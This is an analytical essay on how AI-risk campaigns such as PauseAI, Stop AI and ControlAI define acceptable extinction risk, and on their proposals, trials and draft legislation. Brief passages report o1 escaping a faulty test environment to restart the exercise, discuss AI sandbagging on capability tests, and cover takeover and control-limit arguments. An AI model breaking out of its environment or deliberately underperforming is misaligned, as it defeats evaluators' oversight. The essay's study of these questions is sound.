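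This work could block some of the ways a hostile AI might cause a disaster. But proving that a firewall works is a much smaller task than proving that a superintelligence will not kill everyone, and ARIA does not claim that its current projects attempt the larger one.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI also had to write the program, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. By May 2026, Ammann was planning tools for fleets of AI agents that produce verified software.

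She expects trust to depend increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. In terms of the worked example, AI is rapidly improving the proved limit, but most of the risk comes from the model. AI can also help draft models and look for counterexamples, but someone still has to judge whether a model matches the world.

### What "provably safe" would mean in a campaign's demand

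An AI is provably safe, in the technical sense, if its developers have defined harm, opened their model of the world to inspection and proved that the risk within that model stays below a limit. This standard is far more demanding than passing tests. The remaining risk is whatever the limit allows, plus the risk that the model or the definition of harm is wrong. A campaigner who accepts no risk of extinction would have to reject even a system that met the standard.

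Aviation and nuclear regulators often rely on a looser kind of proof used in engineering, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same for advanced AI. Reviewers would presume that a system was unsafe until its developer convinced them otherwise, using test results and expert opinion as well as any proofs. In one illustration, the paper defines an unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

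None of PauseAI's six wordings of the safety condition mentions a specification, a world model or a numerical limit, so they do not show that the group means "provably safe" in the technical sense. The framework would also fit poorly with PauseAI's treaty, which requires a guarantee before training begins. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the AI and instead rely on checking the system or its outputs before either can affect the world.

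Tegmark is the closest link between the technical idea and the campaigns. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder. In another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed making AGI illegal unless it had provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, and compared this to the rules for selling medicines. Such a bound can allow some risk. His proposal is not evidence of what PauseAI means, but a campaigner who adopted it could demand provable safety without demanding zero risk.

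## Does Stop AI's permanent ban rest on zero tolerance?

PauseAI and Tegmark would both let developers build AGI once they had met some standard of safety, but Stop AI would ban it permanently. Stop AI has given two main reasons. The first is that nobody can show that AGI will stay safe forever, and the second is that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone in the long run. Someone who accepts small risks could still reject AGI for the second reason, but the first rules out even a tiny risk.

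### What Stop AI would ban

Stop AI proposes that governments make companies shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy existing models and permanently ban new ones. It counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose, so the ban would cover nearly every well-known chatbot. Governments would start by destroying any neural network (the type of program behind most modern AI) trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. PauseAI uses the same threshold but would let developers exceed it if they guaranteed safety.

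Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so Stop AI would lower the limit to 10^12 FLOPs, ten trillion times less. This figure seems to be a mistake. Stop AI compares it to the 80 teraFLOPs of Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's figure is a speed of 80 trillion operations per second, and the limit is a total number of operations. Watson would have reached it in an eightieth of a second. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each example, so a tiny network of 100,000 parameters would reach the limit after about 1.7 million examples. A literal limit of 10^12 would leave very little room for the specialised tools Stop AI wants to allow.

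Stop AI accepts that enforcing this limit quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but argues that collapse is better than extinction. Few people would disagree, but the choice is between a fast phase-out and a slow one. That choice depends on how much the slow one would add to the probability of extinction, which Stop AI doesn't estimate. Leaving out the estimate makes sense for someone who tolerates no extra risk, and also for someone who thinks a delay would almost certainly kill everyone.

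The ban would be hard to undo. Stop AI wants a US federal agency whose members are technical experts, gain nothing from AI's development and, "most importantly", believe that controlling AGI is impossible. It worries that anyone else would fail to ban AGI permanently. PauseAI's agency would judge whether developers could build a system safely, whereas the members of Stop AI's would already have decided that nobody could. A developer with good evidence of safety would therefore have no open-minded official to show it to.

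Some of Stop AI's demands have little to do with extinction. The group would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video because of deepfakes, scams and the use of artists' work without permission. It would also let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their jobs. Where biased AI misclassifies people, for example in insurance claims, Stop AI would ban only the uses that do more harm than good, so it is willing to weigh harms against benefits when extinction is not at stake. The group also expects AGI to take most jobs and fears that AGI could destroy democracy, so it might still want a ban if the extinction risk were zero.

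### "Stay safe forever"

Stop AI argues that it makes no sense to build AGI in the hope of curing cancer or fixing climate change without proof "that it will stay safe forever". It argues that no experiment could provide such proof, "so we should never build it".

No experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever, but the same is true of bridges and vaccines, because every experiment ends. It would also be true of an AGI with a one-in-a-billion risk of causing extinction. The argument for a permanent ban therefore depends on the demand for proof, which would keep even that AGI switched off, however many lives it could save. In practice, this 100% standard of proof amounts to zero tolerance of extinction risk.

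Stop AI's July 2025 press release demands "absolute safety" because extinction is an "irrecoverable disaster". This is a good reason to ask for more evidence than engineers need for a bridge, since nobody can learn from a failed attempt, but a weaker reason to ask for perfect evidence. Extinction caused by a pandemic would be just as irrecoverable, and an AI that reduced the risk from pandemics by more than the risk it added would make extinction less likely overall. Stop AI does not discuss this possibility.

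Even a campaigner who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could share Stop AI's immediate complaint. In the same release, the group points out that the companies are nowhere near demonstrating absolute safety, and quotes Sam Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

Of the campaign texts discussed so far, Stop AI's proposal and press release come closest to zero tolerance. Both state a condition with no exception for small risks, and Stop AI uses that condition to justify a permanent ban. The proposal can also be read more mildly, because Stop AI's members clearly believe that the danger is large and may never have considered a risk of one in a billion. Stop AI writes that companies admit a "real chance" of extinction, and it compares what AGI might do to people with what people have done to many less intelligent species.

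### "Greater than 99%"

Stop AI put the probability of AGI causing human extinction above 99% in the October 2024 press release announcing its sit-in at OpenAI. Its reason was that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction.

As it stands, this does not follow. Nobody can prove that a stranger on a train will never commit a murder, but that doesn't make a murder 99% likely. Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who tempered the group's claims about blockades, called the step "a reasoning leap". He then offered a fuller argument, which takes the group's sentence a term at a time:

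- **Experimentally.** No AGI existed when Ellen wrote, so nobody could test one in advance.
- **Mathematically.** An AGI would modify itself while interacting with a much larger world. Ellen thinks that nobody can model all the effects accurately enough to prove that it would stay safe.
- **Eventually.** Complex machinery fails in ways its engineers did not expect. An AGI that had taken over people's jobs and begun to manage their surroundings would fail too, and its failures would "build up toward lethality at some unknown rate". Over a long enough period, Ellen argues, this pushes the risk of extinction above 99%.
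- **Won't.** An AGI might try to prevent its own failures. Ellen replies that there are fundamental limits to control, so it would miss too many of them.
- **Lead to our extinction.** Making and maintaining hardware requires conditions, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals, that kill people. The parts and programs that were best at getting themselves maintained and copied would become more common, as in evolution, and the machines would gradually reshape the environment to suit themselves.
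- **Want.** All this would happen whatever the AGI wanted, because the same process of selection would bend its goals towards the needs of its parts.

The points about experiments and mathematics concern proof, and the rest amount to a prediction. Anyone who believed that prediction could reject AGI without demanding zero risk, because a 99% risk of extinction is above any threshold a reasonable person would choose.

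Ellen's prediction is about the very long run. He doubts his colleagues' warning that AGI could arrive within a year, and he gives no date by which extinction becomes likely.

### Does a small yearly risk add up to 99%?

Ellen's argument needs occasional failures to accumulate into near certainty. Suppose that AGI has a probability *r* of causing extinction in each year that people survive. The probability that it does so within *n* years is:

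1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the yearly risk *r* is 0.1%, the cumulative risk is 9.5% after a century and passes 99% after about 4,600 years. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the cumulative risk eventually passes 99%. But the result is very different if the yearly risk falls.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | However long AGI lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
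| Falls by a hundredth each year | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The cumulative risk approaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Ellen therefore has to show that the yearly risks would not shrink fast enough to keep that sum finite.

One reader of his commentary expected them to shrink, arguing that an AGI that could reflect on itself would try to make its own failure less likely and would avoid relying on any single component that could bring everything down. Most of the danger would then come in a fairly short period after AI first became powerful enough to kill everyone easily.

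Ellen replied that he worried mainly about side effects an AGI never noticed, rather than about its goals breaking down. He argued that an AGI can correct only the failures it can detect and predict, and that the possible interactions between its parts multiply exponentially as it grows, so an increasing share of the dangerous failures would escape its control.

If that is right, the yearly risk might well stay level or rise. But Ellen supports the claim with general limits on control, which at most show that the risk never reaches zero. A risk that halves every year never reaches zero either, yet it can add up to very little. Ellen gives no estimate of the rate, which he calls unknown. He said that the philosopher Anders Sandberg was helping to turn part of the argument into a mathematical model, but that it was not yet in mathematical notation.

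Another reader pointed out that failures in semiconductor factories do not build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that such factories depend on human workers and a human economy, so a factory that harmed too many people could not keep running. An AGI that could maintain itself without people would not face this check. That is a good reason to expect AGI to be more dangerous than a factory, but it does not show that the other safeguards would fail.

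The same reader doubted that arguments from evolution could justify 99% confidence in anything, since respected scientists often get them wrong. Developers might also design AI systems, and the institutions around them, so that harmless systems did better than harmful ones. The reader who expected the risk to shrink suggested dividing power among several independent AGIs, so that the others could contain one that went wrong, much as a democracy limits the damage one person can do. Ellen thought the comparison failed because people in a democracy need roughly the same things to survive, while machines and people need different things.

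Several readers thought the figure would hurt the cause even if the reasoning behind it had some merit. One warned that only a fringe minority believed it, even among people worried about AI. Another said PauseAI's supporters, who were natural allies, would have to disown it. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of how his colleagues had written the release, but defended the argument.

The 99% figure does not appear in Stop AI's proposal, which mentions a model that OpenAI revealed in December 2024, or in the July 2025 release. In the proposal, the group still predicts that AGI "is going to cause our extinction" if China continues to develop it, but it no longer argues for this prediction in these texts. Its formal case for a permanent ban now depends mainly on the demand for proof.

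### Uncontrollable, or only imperfectly controllable?

Ellen takes his limits on control from a list by Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt made the case for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argues that people cannot fully explain or predict even today's AI, so they have little hope of controlling something much more intelligent. Any safety method will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", which Hunt considers unacceptable because a superintelligence would exploit the smallest flaw.

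Hunt argues that a small flaw would create a large risk. A burglar with time to try every combination can open a lock even if it has a million of them. This reasoning may sound like zero tolerance, but someone could accept it and still allow a system whose overall risk really was one in a million.

Yampolskiy himself was less absolute. He agreed with Hunt that every solution would be probabilistic, but thought safety research might still be better than nothing and could perhaps raise the chance of aligned, controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt suggested that an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

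A 2% chance of success is low enough to justify opposing such a system, but it is an estimate that better research could change. Stop AI treats the estimate as settled when it requires regulators to believe that control is "impossible". The requirement also blurs the difference between control that is bound to fail and control that cannot be perfect. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is whether a solution is "good enough".

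Ellen would also accept some risk. He wrote that people should not develop AGI without a sound way of showing that it won't eventually kill everyone, or at least a guarantee that the long-term risk is "below some reasonably tiny % threshold". An AGI with a total risk of one in a billion could meet this standard if its developers could prove the figure.

The condition is stricter than it looks because it covers the whole future. Any constant yearly risk would eventually add up to more than the threshold, so developers would have to show that the risk kept falling, which Ellen does not believe they can do. Still, his remark shows that an organiser of the group could support a permanent ban without holding that every risk is intolerable. The remark comes from his own commentary, and Stop AI's proposal contains no similar exception.

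### The necessity defence

Stop AI expected its blockades to lead to arrests, and planned to argue in court that it had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Lawyers call this the *necessity defence*. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the model instruction for the state's juries, defendants must prove that:

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to someone;
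2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
4. they actually believed that the acts were necessary;
5. a reasonable person would have believed so too;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Each point needs only to be more likely than not. The group could therefore justify its own conduct in court with far weaker evidence than developers would need to prove the "absolute safety" it demands from them.

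A defendant with zero tolerance for extinction risk could use the defence without contradiction. The defence does require weighing harms, but the jury compares the danger from the blockade with the danger from AI and does not consider the benefits of AGI. The comparison would also be easy, because even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a chained door is unlikely to kill anyone.

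A tiny risk would fail on other points, because it would hardly count as an emergency and few reasonable people would think it necessary to break the law over it. Defendants therefore have reason to claim that the danger is large and close. Ellen's 99% doesn't show that it is close, because the figure concerns the distant future. He seems to have seen the problem, since he wrote that the defendants would testify about imminent harms and "not just extinction risk".

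The case of Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley and one of Stop AI's lead organisers, was the first to reach trial. On 22 February 2025 she and other members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, but they refused.

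Cydney Hayes reported in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity. A member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena in November 2025 while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but the court quashed it the following month. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness.

In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the interference charge over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her term on 14 August.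 IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. This is weak evidence of how dangerous the jurors thought AI was, because the necessity defence requires all six of its conditions to be met, and police had offered her a legal alternative a few feet away.

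Other activists have had little success with the necessity defence. A California appeal court rejected it in an animal-rights trespass case, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. But the court held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue that he sincerely, if wrongly, believed necessity made his trespass legal, since a law professor and a former prosecutor had advised him that it did.

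### The group since late 2025

In the proposal, Stop AI calls for doing "everything possible, short of violence" to prevent AGI. The group therefore puts nonviolence ahead of even preventing extinction. In late 2025, co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence (Fortune, 2026). Stop AI expelled him and told the police that it feared for the safety of AI developers. Nobody in the group had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial, when she asked him in a livestreamed press conference to get in touch.

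The position of his co-founder Guido Reichstadter is less clear. In 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices, demanding that Dario Amodei meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. He was also one of three activists facing charges over a 2024 blockade of OpenAI. In November 2025 the court postponed their trial to 5 December (Levy 2025, for KALW radio). In early December officers booked him into the county jail for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed him in 2025, but he spoke at the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with the group.

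Kaufmyn and her colleagues have since begun to direct their protests at City Hall as well as the companies, because they think it is legislators who need to stop AI development. She hopes to persuade all of San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators. About 20 people attended the press conference where she announced this.

The group has also changed its wording. On its Bluesky account in January 2026, Stop AI (2026) called for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence", a technology that it said "could" end all human life. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's chatbots in use and would be far narrower than the proposal, which covers every model that matches GPT-4. But at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the group still called for a full stop to both AGI and superintelligence, so the new wording may not reflect a change of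 policy.

Narrowing the ban to fewer systems would not make Stop AI more tolerant of risk, because the group still names no level of safety at which governments could allow a superintelligence.

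## What do politicians who sign ControlAI's statement agree to?

ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence, but the British politicians who support its campaign have signed a much milder statement. A politician could agree with all four sentences of ControlAI's UK *Campaign Statement* without wanting to ban or pause anything.

### The British statement, sentence by sentence

The first sentence of ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, which they did in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. On this point, signatories agree only that these people said so, which is true whatever the size of the risk.

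In the second sentence, signatories agree that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services, so politicians can sign without seeming hostile to technology.

The third sentence is the boldest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The word "would" does not allow for a superintelligence that people keep under control. But a country can lose its security without anyone dying, so a politician can sign the statement without believing that extinction is likely.

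In the statement's last sentence, signatories ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so Labour MPs who sign are asking the government to keep their own party's promise. "Binding regulation" could mean anything from compulsory safety tests to a ban.

The statement doesn't mention a probability of extinction, an acceptable level of risk, a pause or a ban. Someone with zero tolerance for extinction risk could sign it as a first step, and so could someone who would accept a risk of one in a million. If anything, the wording fits the second view better, because the stated aim is only to "mitigate the risks of AI".

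### Different requests for different audiences

ControlAI asks Canadian politicians for much more. Signatories to the Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* call on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. They also say experts have warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This goes further than the 2023 sentence, which gave the two dangers similar priority without comparing their size. The published list has thirteen entries, one of which covers all the Bloc Québécois MPs.

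The Canadian demand has no condition for lifting the prohibition. Yet ControlAI promotes it with the same call for "an acceptable level" of risk that appears on its home page. The home page attributes the words to Stuart Russell and the Canadian page attributes them to the AI researcher David Krueger, so one attribution may be a mistake.

Members of the public can sign a third text, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which has more than 200,000 signatures. Signatories ask their own governments to "immediately introduce binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". Which models the rules would cover depends on the meaning of "dangerous", which ControlAI doesn't define there. Like "safe", the word may leave room for a small risk.

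By September 2026, ControlAI was also asking British lawmakers to support a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill against superintelligence and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

| Text | Who signs | What they ask for | Is it a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
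| UK statement | British lawmakers | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | No |
| Canadian statement | Canadian MPs and senators | An international prohibition of superintelligence | Yes |
| Public statement | Anyone | Binding rules against "dangerous" models | Yes, of models that count as dangerous |
| Letter of September 2026 | British MPs and peers | A British ban and an international agreement | Yes |

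This is partly because the British statement came first and ControlAI uses it as an early stage in a longer process. An evaluation of the campaign, co-written by a forum user who posts as lgonza, describes a "funnel" in which a politician is briefed, signs, speaks publicly and then acts in parliament. A mild statement brings more people into the funnel. On the page with the British statement, ControlAI also invites MPs to champion a bill, so signatories could see that a larger request might follow.

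The texts also differ because their audiences can do different things. British ministers had made a promise that MPs could hold them to. The public text refers to "my government" and has to make sense in any country. The final aim everywhere is a treaty, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards one.

This approach makes it easy to overstate what the signatories support. On a page about its British work, ControlAI says that more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign on extinction risk, and further down it says it is calling for a prohibition. A hurried reader could conclude that all of those lawmakers want a prohibition.

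### What the signatories themselves want

Some signatories want a ban, but others have asked for much less. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success for her would be serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat "with guardrails put in place". Her mention of guardrails suggests that she expects the technology to be used.

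Philip Hunt, another Labour peer, opened a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), he thanked ControlAI for its support and urged the government to ensure that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner". He also praised the committee that proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo experiments at a time when embryos could survive only two days in a laboratory. That limit settled the moral question before the technology arrived, but it also allowed research up to day 14.

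In the same debate, the Bishop of Hereford, who has also signed, supported a moratorium until people could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. His condition would be hard to meet, but it has little to do with the size of the risk.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former defence secretary Des Browne recalls that some scientists feared the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead, and Browne doesn't criticise them for it. He objects that today's scientists have not calculated that the risk from superintelligence is negligible, and instead warn that they have no means of controlling it. Someone with zero tolerance for extinction risk would have objected to the nuclear test too, so Browne seems to want something closer to a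 proof standard, even though he argues for an outright ban. He also signed the October 2025 international statement, which leaves open a way for the prohibition to end.

Paul Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer who is not on ControlAI's published list, came closest to naming a figure. He said in the January debate that "even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". Both industries operate at risks far below 1%, so the comparison supports a strict threshold.

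Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and independent peer who is not on the list either, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. But he wanted ministers to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and to consider forcing companies to open their models to safety testing. Such a requirement would be binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is all that signatories of the British statement call for.

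### The campaign's record

ControlAI says it began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign by early December 2025. The total reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

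Parliament began to discuss the subject at about the same time, though ControlAI was not behind every debate. The MP who opened a debate on 10 December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI for their help (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025)). On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a ControlAI signatory, opened a debate in the Lords. He urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared that they might have only about five years to do so (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). Hunt's debate followed three weeks later. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the technology minister Liz Lloyd rejected his proposed moratorium, arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI.

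In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input and supported by 11 MPs, would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. An emergency would require a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm, with no numerical threshold. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could also put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

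In their evaluation, lgonza and a co-author ranked the recruitment drive among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. They compared it with eight other campaigns by number of sign-ups, speed, staff size and starting point. They found that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported ControlAI signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these produced only five to ten signatures.

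The evaluators are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They declared this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

By their figures, ControlAI compares less well if only Westminster politicians count. It recruited about six a month, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, recruited about seven MPs a month, and Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law recruited nearly ten. Both campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked, such as a cause the public already knew, and Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff.

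The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour, the climate campaign they consider most similar. But politicians who support Zero Hour back a particular bill, while those who sign ControlAI's statement only ask ministers to keep an existing promise. ControlAI's own letter of September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. It has about 70 signatories, not far below the 93 Westminster signatories of May, which suggests that many British supporters were probably willing to go further than the original statement.

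Signatures are also a poor measure of influence over policy. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025 with companies and others who favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI.

### A Narrow Path

ControlAI explained its fuller position in *A Narrow Path*, a plan that it published in October 2024. The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries adopt laws and build institutions that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
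- **Phase 1, stability.** An international system keeps those rules in force despite rivalry between states and attempts to cheat.
- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and use that knowledge to build "transformative" AI that stays under human control.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Committing to a number made the authors check whether their measures together would hold for that long. The figure does not come from a calculation of risk. Miotti thought superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years, and that governments would need most of two decades to build the necessary institutions.

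During those years, among other rules, developers could not use AI to make substantial improvements to other AI, because a system that improved itself at machine speed could soon escape any other limit. The rule applies to what ControlAI calls *found systems*, programs produced by mathematical optimisation instead of being written line by line by people. Developers could not use GPT-4 to do much of the work of building GPT-5, for example, but they could use it to take minutes at a meeting about GPT-5.

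Developers also could not build AI capable of breaking out of its environment. Miotti gave the example of OpenAI's o1 model. During testing, o1 was given a faulty hacking exercise, gained access to the system running the test, and started a new copy of the exercise that it could solve. Developers would have to show that they were not building such models, and remove or contain the ability if they found it.

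A third rule forbids *unbounded* AI, meaning systems whose abilities the developer cannot predict before release. Licences and limits on computing power would support all these rules. Regulators would also test AI against human remote workers and treat any system that outperformed them as having exceeded the computing limit.

Miotti does not give an acceptable probability of extinction when he explains these rules, but he does describe how much confidence he would want. He said a developer of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, could be "maybe not 100% certain" that it would do only that, but could give a very confident estimate. He would also accept the absence of any chemistry in a model's training data as sufficient proof that it could not discuss chemical weapons. He would therefore accept less than certainty, although both examples concern the limits of a system's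 abilities, not the chance that it would kill everyone.

He also suggested that if scientists could find the level of intelligence at which AI becomes able to overpower people, regulators could apply a *safety factor* and stop development some way below it. Engineers use safety factors to make failure unlikely in structures that could fail, for example by designing a bridge to carry several times its expected load.

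Miotti told the interviewer that "the world is made of trade-offs," including one between speed and safety. But he believes that everyone will die if anybody is free to build superintelligence now.

The plan is less clear about whether anyone would ever be allowed to build superintelligence. Miotti said that humanity cannot afford to develop it "until we know how to control it", which sounds like a pause. Yet the plan's third phase is for transformative AI, which he distinguished from superintelligence. Before that phase, an international laboratory would do the most advanced permitted research and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. Miotti also doubted that anyone could predict the limits of a "God-like" system. In his later interview for the Institute, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, he advocated a worldwide ban on AI that can outsmart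 and overpower people.

Most criticism of the plan has concerned whether it would work. The futurist David Wood chaired a discussion of the plan and collected questions from the audience in *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024). One person worried that a few states or people would entrench their power while everyone else was still trying to complete the first phase. Another objected that major powers would have vetoes on the plan's executive board, as they do at the UN Security Council, and said that a veto had helped defeat plans for international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. Robert Whitfield, a panellist, answered that governments could agree on a treaty with vetoes much faster, and could replace it with a stronger one after stopping the race to AGI.

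Someone else in the audience asked whether limiting AI would also limit its ability to solve other existential problems. Wood replied that specialised AI could contribute decisively to solving them. If he is right, a long ban would sacrifice much less, but he did not estimate what would be lost.

In June 2025 Apart Research ran a competition to find weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), conceded that even its improvements to the plan would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised the entry for pointing out that countries had too little incentive to join the treaty, and that an AI might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities. The plan therefore leaves some risk of extinction even if governments adopt it, as any enforceable plan would.

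### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The bill that Sobel introduced in September 2026 is far more precise than any of the statements. Under the draft published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence in the UK could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

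The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising, evading or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The ban would not apply to a developer who proved that a system lacked this ability. It would probably still apply if the system had the ability but the developer proved that it would never use it because its goals were perfectly aligned with ours.

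How the draft treats risk depends on what the developer is doing:

| Activity | When it would be a crime | Does the size of the risk matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to build a superintelligence | Always | No |
| Work that might produce one unintentionally | If the risk is "substantial" and a reasonable person would not have taken it | Yes |
| Deliberately building AI to do AI research largely by itself | Always | No |
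| Ignoring the government's required precautions | If there is no reasonable excuse | Yes, because the burden must be proportionate to the risk |

The first row resembles zero tolerance. Someone who set out to build a superintelligence could not plead that it would bring benefits "of any kind", or that they had followed a voluntary safety code. A court deciding whether someone had been reckless would consider only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence's creation, not those for managing it afterwards, so a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple proposed would not help the defence.

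The second and fourth rows are different. A developer could lawfully take a small risk of creating a superintelligence by accident, and therefore a smaller risk of causing extinction. Ministers would have to show that the precautions they imposed gave a "reasonable degree of assurance" and went no further than the identified dangers required. A lawmaker who thought every chance of extinction intolerable would have no reason to protect developers from excessive precautions. The draft therefore bans superintelligence absolutely but applies ordinary legal standards to the risk of building one by accident.

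The ban would still cover much more than superintelligence. The draft lists four "precursor skills" that suggest an AI is getting close to it: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately making an AI materially better at any of these without meaningful human direction would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was unintentional, a court would presume that the risk was substantial. Miotti writes in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system by itself. A company that trained a similar model in Britain could therefore be taken to court, even if nobody thought the model was a superintelligence.

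The draft's purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence, and it would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. It has no expiry date, makes no exception for a superintelligence that developers have shown to be safe, and gives ministers no power to license one. In these respects it is stricter than *A Narrow Path*, and as close to a permanent ban as an ordinary British law can be.

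This is weaker evidence of zero tolerance than it may seem, because Parliament can repeal any law and few criminal laws include a date or a test for their own repeal. Miotti compares superintelligence to a nuclear weapon in someone's back garden, which is illegal however unlikely it is to explode. Sobel's own argument is based on what people know now. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, he told the Commons that no company, government or individual "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If somebody learned how, his main reason for the law would no longer apply, but the law would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

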